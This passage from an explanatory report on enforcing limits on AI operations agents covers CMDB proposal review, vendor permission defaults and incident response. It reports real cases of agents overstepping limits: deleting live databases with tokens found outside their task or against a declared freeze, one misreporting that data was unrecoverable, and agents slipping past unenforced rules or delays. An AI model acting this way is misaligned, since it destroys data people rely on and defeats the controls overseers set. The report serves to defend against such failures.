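|---|---|---|
| Saturday 02:50 | The agent proposes moving `pay-03` to "retired equipment" | 31 |
| Sunday 16:00 | Another payment server fails. An engineer puts `pay-03` back to work and changes its status from "retired" to "in use" | 32 |
| Monday 09:10 | The reviewer accepts the proposal on Saturday's evidence | 32 |
| Monday 09:11 | The applying account expects version 31, finds 32 and refuses the edit | 32 |

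Without the final check, the configuration database would have listed a working payment server as retired. The agent could then have restarted it during Monday's orders without asking anyone.

Comparing only the old value of the edited field would have missed the problem, because the engineer had changed only the status and the "supports" field still read "payment service" on Monday. Checking a version number for the whole record catches this, but it also blocks a sound proposal when someone corrects an unrelated detail, such as the server's shelf number. Brackley returns a blocked proposal to the agent, which rechecks its evidence and resubmits. The comparison and the edit must happen in one database operation, or a colleague could change the record between them.

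If the engineer had forgotten to update the CMDB on Sunday, the version would still have been 31. Brackley therefore repeats the traffic search just before applying an edit, and its proposals expire after a week.

Programmers have long used a similar procedure called a pull request. The author submits a set of edits to shared code, automatic tests run, and a colleague reads the removed and added lines before anyone merges the edits. The software reports a conflict if two people have edited the same lines, but it usually merges edits to different lines, even when they don't work together. A CMDB that compared only single fields could likewise accept incompatible changes to different fields.

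Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud systems, offers a closer parallel. It produces a plan of what it would create, change or delete, which an engineer can save, review and apply later. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its own record of the systems has changed since the plan was made, but it can miss a change that someone made outside Terraform.

### What ServiceNow's agents may write

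ServiceNow's *Managing proposed changes* describes an existing feature for proposing edits to a record's fields and relationships. The record keeps its old data until someone applies the proposal, so a rejected proposal leaves nothing to reverse. In the newer Service Operations Workspace, the reviewer sees the current value, the proposed value and the time of the proposal, and can apply it only once the related change request has reached the "Implement" stage. *Propose a single change to a CI in Service Operations Workspace* mentions no check that the record has stayed the same since the proposal was made.

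This feature helps careful staff plan their edits, but by itself it isn't a hard limit on an agent. The same role can both propose a change and apply it. On the older form, one button saves a proposal and another edits the record immediately. Customers can write tests for proposals, but nobody has to run them, and a failed test doesn't stop the edit. Brackley therefore keeps the agent's proposals in a separate table, the only place the agent's account can write.

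ServiceNow's *Using agentic workflows in Now Assist for CMDB* describes agents that can change the configuration database (CMDB) as well as propose changes to it. They can create records and life-cycle policies, and clean up duplicates after an administrator has reviewed the recommendations. The guide calls agent records "read only" by default, but this applies to the agents' definitions and doesn't restrict what the agents do to the CMDB.

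An access list can be misleading in the same way. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that these lists determine who may start an agent, not what it may do afterwards. By default, the agent has the rights of the person who started it, so an agent started by an administrator could work with an administrator's rights unless the customer has masked some of them. A dedicated account avoids this if it has only the rights to read and propose.

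In a demonstration by a ServiceNow employee, brianquinn, only the agent's written instructions require it to get the user's confirmation before filling in a missing field on many records at once. The instructions repeat this requirement, but the tool that makes the updates is set to "Autonomous", which would let them run if the agent didn't ask. The employee presents the example as educational and not ready for live use, but a company could easily copy its settings along with its code.

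Even correctly set access rights need regular testing, because suppliers change what their roles allow. According to ServiceNow's *Create a CI using Now Assist*, the role required to create records with the company's agent changed from editor to administrator and back over three versions. Brackley should therefore repeat its test of the forbidden edit after each upgrade.

### Three ways to allow more edits

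Brackley could work faster by letting the agent edit records directly and reversing any mistakes, but restoring an old value doesn't undo everything the wrong one caused. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard et al., 2026) describes how one edit can set off a chain of rules that changes other tables, starts service clocks and schedules notifications. Resetting the field wouldn't recall a notification or undo a restart that the wrong record had allowed, and it might erase a colleague's later correction. Delayed deletion, which keeps removed records recoverable for a while, has the same weakness.

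These chains are also hard to foresee. Nair and colleagues, most of whom work at ServiceNow, asked models to list every field that would change after an action, along with its new value. They scored the answers by overlap:

`overlap = changes in both lists ÷ changes in either list`

Four leading models scored between 38 and 42 per cent when given the relevant rules, and about 10 per cent without them. Newer models may do better, and the test used invented database structures. But a reviewer who sees only the old and new values also lacks the rules, so it would help to try important edits in a test copy and attach the resulting changes to the proposal.

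Another option is to let the agent edit only selected fields. ServiceNow can restrict a data source to named fields, but ServiceNow's *Reconciliation rules* explains that a rule for a narrower class of records overrides the general one. A restriction on all computers might therefore not apply to Linux servers.

Choosing which fields an agent may edit directly is harder. According to brianquinn, automatic discovery often fails to fill in an item's owner, managing team and environment (such as test or live). An agent would be most useful for these fields, but other decisions depend on them. For example, changing an item's environment from "live" to "test" could remove the need for approval. Brackley could safely let an agent edit descriptions and shelf numbers directly, but this would save only a little work.

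The company could also accept a proposal automatically if a discovery tool, which scans the network for equipment and software, independently finds the same value. ServiceNow has rules that choose the value most sources report, but three sources that copied the same old spreadsheet would override one correct scan. The agent's own reports must not count towards the total. ServiceNow also warns that a ban on a source creating new records has no effect while these majority rules apply.

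### Reviewing 400 proposals a day

The agent might submit 400 proposals a day after a warehouse move. If each takes two minutes to review, the total is:

`400 × 2 minutes = 800 minutes = 13 hours 20 minutes`

Reviewing 400 proposals a day at two minutes each is more than one person can do, and approval fatigue would probably set in long before the end. Someone who reviewed for six hours a day would finish 180, so the backlog would grow by 220 a day. Older proposals would then be more likely to fail the version check.

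The agent's work may also cost less than the reviewer's. Gilat and colleagues put the cost of investigating one resource at $0.63, excluding initial set-up. Two minutes of a reviewer's time cost $1.33 at $40 an hour. A company that pays only for more investigation will soon have more proposals than it can review.

| Method | Review time a day | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Review every proposal separately | 13 hours 20 minutes | Nothing, if the reviewers stay attentive |
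| Group them into 40 batches of ten, at five minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes | A close look at each record |
| Review a random tenth and apply the rest | 1 hour 20 minutes | Any review of the other 360 |
| Accept 240 that discovery confirms and review the rest | 5 hours 20 minutes | Protection against mistakes in the discovery data |

Batching works when many edits have one cause, such as 60 scanners moving to the new warehouse. The reviewer can check the reason once and look for odd entries. But the reviewer could easily miss a payment server that the agent has wrongly included among the scanners. Brackley could keep servers out of such batches, and it should still check the version of each record separately.

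Sampling measures the agent's error rate but prevents few errors. If 2 per cent of proposals are wrong, the agent submits eight bad ones a day, and the reviewer would catch fewer than one on average. After a week the sample would probably reveal the problem, but about 36 wrong edits would already be in the CMDB. A single wrong dependency would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping review. Sampling therefore removes the hard limit for most edits, because the agent alone decides what goes into the record.

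Automatic acceptance weakens the limit but does not remove it, since a fixed rule outside the model still determines which changes are accepted. Automatic acceptance suits facts that a scan can establish, such as the amount of memory in a server. A scan can also detect that two servers communicate, but not necessarily whether one could stop the other from working.

Brackley could combine the methods according to what each field affects. Suppose discovery confirms 240 routine values, 130 more fall into 13 batches, and 30 proposals concern dependencies, owners or critical systems. At five minutes per batch and four minutes for each of the 30 proposals, the work takes just over three hours. If the queue still grows, Brackley can cap the number of open proposals and have software put those affecting critical systems first.

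## How limits fail in operation

Even a correctly drafted rule fails if the agent reaches the target by a route the rule doesn't cover, or if nothing enforces the rule. Deletions are the best-documented failures, partly because customers notice them. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data security company Cyera, draws on public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Of 344 incidents at companies, 137 caused real damage, 65 of them by deleting data, according to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. In nearly every case, the agent could use a command line or a code repository and didn't ask before running dangerous commands. Cyera sells protection against such incidents, and companies seldom publicise small ones, so the figures don't show how often agents cause damage.

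### An unprotected route at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live database. The deletion took about nine seconds, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

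PocketOS's written rules prohibited destructive commands, but nothing enforced them. Railway had a working safeguard in its dashboard, which held every deleted volume for 48 hours in case someone changed their mind. But the agent sent its deletion request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service, and an old part of that API deleted volumes immediately.

The agent did this with an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. According to founder Jer Crane, whose account ETC Maryland republished, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Crane claimed that every Railway token had full rights. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but admitted that the broadest kind was the easiest to create.

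The request carried a valid token, so a legal analysis published by Mondaq is wrong to call it "unauthenticated". That description would suggest a stricter login check, which would have accepted the token. A gateway that checked only the agent's listed tools might not have stopped the request either, because it went straight to Railway. Railway's own software and the token's permissions were the dependable places to stop it.

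On Saturday morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars that no longer appeared in the booking records. Railway's ordinary backups seemed to have been deleted along with the volume, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. After its chief executive and Crane made contact on Sunday, the company restored the data within 30 minutes. Most of the disruption came from the time it took to learn that the data could be restored.

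Railway then changed the API so that it also holds deleted volumes for 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288*, and delayed the deletion of their backups. Abdelwahab promised only to look again at how the product presents the choices for tokens. The delay makes this mistake reversible, but an agent that finds an account-wide token can still misuse it in other ways.

Railway's chief executive first responded to Crane by saying that the company had tests for this. Railway does continuously test the assistant built into its own product, but those tests show little about what another company's agent might do with a stray token and an old API.

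### How delayed deletion works

An earlier article by Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the dashboard's delay in detail. After checking that the person may delete the volume, the software works through these steps:

1. It marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours away.
2. It emails the administrators.
3. It waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to pass.
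4. If someone cancels, it restores the volume. Otherwise it deletes the data permanently.

If an error interrupts this process, the software clears the deletion time and reports the failure, so the data survives. But the published code deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't specify a delay, or if the user or the record of the change is missing. The delay therefore fails open, and a request from a program is more likely to lack those details than one from the dashboard. (The deletion in April may have run through different code.) A safer design would delay every deletion by default and require special permission for an immediate one.

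The process also accepts a signal that ends the wait early, which is useful when a company must erase something at once. Brackley would have to deny its agent permission to send that signal. Otherwise, an agent trying to free up storage could schedule a deletion and then skip the wait.

A 48-hour delay may also be too short. If Brackley's agent deleted an archive at 16:00 on a Friday, the data would disappear at 16:00 on Sunday, before the finance team returned to work. PocketOS noticed its loss quickly because its customers couldn't work, but nobody would notice over a weekend that last year's invoices were missing. A four-day delay would cover an ordinary weekend and a Monday holiday, but would need a little more storage.

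### A code freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose software writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He had declared a "code and action freeze". He had also told the agent eleven times not to make changes, according to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent had concluded that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix.

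The freeze was a policy statement, and repeating it ten more times didn't change what the agent's credentials allowed. At the time, Replit used one database for previews, testing and live data, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains. Any permission the agent needed for testing therefore also applied to the live records.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in a post quoted by The Stack that this would prevent such deletions "categorically". That is true only as long as the agent's development credentials can't open the live database. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan changes but not make them, which is closer to what Lemkin had meant by a freeze.

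At Brackley, a freeze before the Christmas sales should likewise be a setting that removes the agent's permission to install releases and edit data. A manager could turn it on in a minute, and an engineer could test it by asking the agent to install a harmless release.

Railway's delay on volumes wouldn't have helped Lemkin, because his agent deleted data inside a database and left the storage in place. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it from a backup. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the company had since made the agent search Replit's documentation before answering such questions. Asking the hosting company is still better, because someone whose agent wrongly says the data is gone could stop looking for it.

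### Inherited rights and the AWS outage

A separate database protects live data only if the agent has no access rights to the live data, and an agent that works through an engineer's account often inherits the engineer's rights.

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to its sources, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports both this account and Amazon's reply.

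| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and rebuild part of a live system | User error, because someone had misconfigured the access controls |
| The agent's rights | The same as the engineer's | The engineer's permissions were "broader than expected" |
| Approval | No second person had to agree, although that would normally be required | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
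| Extent | A 13-hour interruption, and a second outage involving another AI tool | One brief interruption to one service, and no second event that affected AWS |

Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and a person with those permissions could indeed have deleted the environment. The two accounts are more compatible than they look, because a limit on the agent would have had to restrict exactly the access that Amazon calls misconfigured. But neither account establishes whether an engineer working alone would have chosen such a drastic repair.

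Kiro's default request for authorisation is also a weak safeguard if it goes to the engineer who assigned the task, because nobody else reviews the decision. Amazon responded to the outage partly by requiring peer review for access to live systems. Brackley would also give the agent its own account, so that it never inherits an engineer's unusually broad rights.

The same problem arises on a single laptop. @IT describes a case from December 2025 in which a user asked Claude Code to tidy the packages in an old project. The agent ran a deletion command that covered the user's whole home folder, including saved passwords. An agent's account on the computer should therefore be able to open only the project folder.

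### Partial coverage in Azure SRE Agent

In the cases so far, the agent either had too much access or took a route with no limit on it. A product can also enforce a limit on some actions but not others. The review mode of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, for example, doesn't cover emails and chat posts. If Brackley used the product, the agent could wait for permission to restart the payment service but email 38 customers without permission to say that their refunds had arrived, and those emails couldn't be recalled.

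Microsoft offers two ways to close this gap: access rules for individual tools, and hooks, which are checks that run at chosen points in the agent's work. *Agent Hooks* (Suri, 2026) introduced the hooks as a way to block dangerous operations without building separate software. Either would work for outgoing email, but only if the customer adds it.

Settings that a customer never touched can change as well. Microsoft's documentation describes different defaults in March and October 2026:

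| Setting | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new agent's general mode | Review | Review |
| A new plan for responding to incidents | Review | Autonomous |
| A new scheduled task | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| What the general mode does | Sets the most freedom any plan or task may have | Applies only where a plan or task has no mode of its own |

In March, Microsoft said that an agent whose general mode was set to review couldn't act alone, whatever its individual plans and tasks specified. By June, according to a later copy of the same Microsoft page, the general mode applied only when a plan or task didn't specify its own, and new response plans were autonomous by default. An administrator who saw "Review" on the agent's main settings page in October could therefore be looking at an agent that restarts live servers without asking for approval. Microsoft still recommends review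 mode for production incidents, which contradicts its default for new plans.

A change of default is harder to notice because it normally doesn't affect existing plans. Brackley's payment plan from March might still require approval, while a warehouse plan that the same engineer created in October by following the same steps would not. Engineers can fix this by setting the mode explicitly in every plan and having software compare the actual settings with the intended ones each week.

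### Wrong facts after an outage

A check that covers every route will still allow the wrong action if it relies on outdated facts. The danger is greatest just after an outage, when records may not show which actions went through. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* discusses the roughly 24-hour disruption to Microsoft 365 on 12 and 13 November 2026. No AI agent caused it, but the article argues that an agent reconnecting after such an outage might retry unfinished work and place the same order twice.

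Suppose Brackley's agent sends a $240 refund at 11:00 on a Tuesday. The payment company pays the customer, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. Brackley's records show an unfinished refund, so the agent sends it again. The second refund is within working hours and below every limit on amounts, so it goes through and the customer receives $480 in total.

Brackley can prevent duplicate refunds by attaching to each refund a reference derived from the original charge. If the payment company receives the same reference again, it returns the earlier result without paying again. The enforcement point should also treat "unknown" as a separate state from "failed" and refuse retries of any refund in the unknown state until software has compared Brackley's records with the payment company's.

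The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, took a similar approach. It kept online payments closed over the weekend after Microsoft began restoring service, then reopened its online services one by one after checks. Brackley could likewise restore its agent's permissions gradually, starting with reading logs and ending with payments.

An agent's ordinary work can also introduce wrong facts, as when it lowers an incident's priority before closing it. In the PocketOS case, the agent later wrote that it had guessed the volume belonged only to staging. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, but software could easily have looked up which environments used the volume and refused the deletion if one of them was live.

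### Old exceptions and new tools

An exception can outlast the reason for granting it. In Microsoft's product, an administrator can create a scheduled task with more freedom than the agent's general mode allows. The product checks whether this is allowed only when someone creates the task, and the task then keeps its own mode. If Brackley created an autonomous clean-up task in May and put the agent back into review mode after an accident in June, the task would keep running without approval. Under the ceiling that Microsoft described in March, returning the agent to review mode would have restrained the task too.

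The token at PocketOS was also a standing exception, though nobody had thought of it as one. Someone created it for a small job, and afterwards it stayed on a disk, still valid. Employees add more exceptions when they switch off prompts that annoy them. Brackley therefore gives each exception an owner and an end date, and anyone who still needs it has to renew it. Forgotten renewals will occasionally interrupt legitimate work, but the interruption at least draws attention to the exception.

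New tools create the opposite problem, because existing rules may not cover them. Microsoft has announced that Azure SRE Agent can now also investigate systems on AWS and Google Cloud. A customer's rule against Azure's deletion commands wouldn't block an AWS command that does the same thing. Even within Azure, Microsoft says the agent can run anything available through the command-line tool, so a list of forbidden commands would need regular updates.

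It's safer to give the agent's account at each cloud provider only the permissions it needs. If the new AWS connection has read-only access, the missing rule does no harm.

People sometimes add a safeguard but forget older routes that bypass it. Railway introduced delayed deletion for whole projects first, then for volumes in the dashboard, but left the old API unchanged. Whenever Brackley adds a safeguard, it should therefore also list the older ways of performing the same action and either protect them or turn them off.

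### How operators find the gaps

An inventory of routes starts with the action to be limited and lists every way of carrying it out. For deleting Brackley's order database, it might look like this:

| Route | Who or what can use it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company's dashboard | Two administrators | Deletion after 48 hours |
| Hosting company's current API | The software that installs releases | Deletion after 48 hours |
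| Hosting company's old API | Anyone with a token from 2023 | Immediate deletion |
| Command inside the database | The agent's diagnostic tool | Immediate deletion |

Two of the four routes pass through the delay, so coverage is 50 per cent. Protecting a third would raise coverage to 75 per cent but would not make the database three-quarters safe, because an agent trying to solve a problem needs only one working route. The PocketOS agent found one that its owners had forgotten.

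The inventory will miss routes that nobody remembers, so Brackley also compares two logs. Suppose the ticketing system recorded 412 changes by the agent's account last week, while the enforcement point recorded verdicts for 405 of them. The other seven reached the ticketing system by another route, perhaps a bulk import, and an engineer should trace them. This comparison can't catch an agent using somebody else's token, because the target system records that person's name. To guard against that, Brackley needs to scan the machines where its agents run for stored passwords and tokens, and remove or replace any it finds.

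Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that some incidents in 2026 involved agents acting beyond their authorised scope during tests in which the safeguards had not been set up as intended. A scheduled test would show whether a safeguard is on. Each morning, software could create a dummy P1 incident and try to close it with the agent's credentials. It could also ask the hosting company's API to delete an empty volume, confirm that the volume is still recoverable, and cancel the deletion. If the incident closes or the volume is permanently deleted, the software would alert an engineer.

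The interval between tests matters because a broken limit gives no sign of being broken. If the agent attempts a forbidden payment once every 30 days on average, and the limit breaks just after a test, the chance of an attempt before the next test is:

`1 − e^(−days between tests ÷ 30)`

That comes to about 3 per cent with a daily test and 21 per cent with a weekly one. An automatic test costs almost nothing, so Brackley might as well run it every day. It should also cover newly created settings. After the default changed in Azure SRE Agent, a daily test of an old response plan would still have passed, but a test that created a new plan each time would have failed.

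Counts of refusals can reveal a broken limit too, but only if refusals are common. Assuming that refusals occur independently, the chance of a week without any is:

`e^(−usual number of refusals per week)`

If a rule usually refuses ten calls a week, a week with none would happen by chance about once in 22,000 weeks, so an engineer should investigate. If it usually refuses one call a week, about 37 per cent of weeks will have none, so a week without refusals is little evidence that the rule has failed. Most of Brackley's limits refuse calls this rarely, so it needs the daily tests. A sudden rise in refusals is also worth investigating, since an update to a tool may have made the rule block legitimate work.

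Brackley also counts overrides, the cases in which a person lets a refused action through. If finance managers release 18 of the 20 refunds that the daily total blocked, the total is probably too low. But if they release each one within a few seconds, they may not be reading them, and raising the total would only hide that. The record of overrides should include who allowed each action and how long they took.

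### Limiting the damage

Some failures will get past these limits, so the damage also depends on how much a company can undo. Cyera estimates that compulsory human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of its 344 incidents. That estimate depends on people refusing bad requests, which Anthropic's testers seldom did. Making actions reversible helps even if nobody was paying attention when the agent acted.

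When an agent edits records, a saved copy of the old value serves the same purpose as a delay. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent updated records from job forms and could overwrite good ones. A consultant added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary area, so an employee can undo a mistake. Another adviser recommended making critical changes with ordinary scripts that each write an "undo file" containing either the original state or the exact steps to restore it. Brackley could require an undo file before the enforcement point allows any bulk edit. As with edits to the CMDB, though, this would restore the record but not reverse the effects of a bad edit.

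Credentials that can delete the original data must not be able to delete its backups. PocketOS thought its data was backed up, but the copies were in the same volume as the database. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished episodes of a Swedish television series from a production server. The backup system had also failed, so the producers had to edit the whole season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor" and denied that an agent had acted independently, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

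A company can only learn whether its backups work by restoring one. Every month, Brackley restores its order database to a spare server and checks that the latest orders are there. It also learns how long a restoration takes and how much recent data is missing. If the last good backup is from midnight, a deletion at 16:00 loses 16 hours of orders. If the nightly job stopped working in January and nobody checked, the deletion could lose months of orders.

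Revoking an agent's credentials stops it from taking further actions. Nobody could have revoked a token in time to prevent a nine-second deletion, but revocation helps when a faulty agent repeats a mistake, such as sending refund after refund. Short-lived tokens help because they expire even if nobody notices the problem.

The order of these steps matters in an emergency. Abdelwahab warns that an agent which has made a mistake tends to carry on, and may make things worse while trying to repair it. Brackley's engineer on call should therefore:

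1. Revoke the agent's credentials and any others stored where it could read them.
2. Stop its queued payments and scheduled tasks, which may run under a different account.
3. Cancel any deletions that are still waiting.
4. Call the hosting company before accepting that data is lost.
5. Restore what is missing, then compare the records with those of outside companies before turning the agent back on.

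Brackley keeps these instructions and the hosting company's emergency number on paper and outside the systems the agent can change. Once a year, the engineers practise the first two steps on a working day, because cancelling a shared credential may also stop the website.
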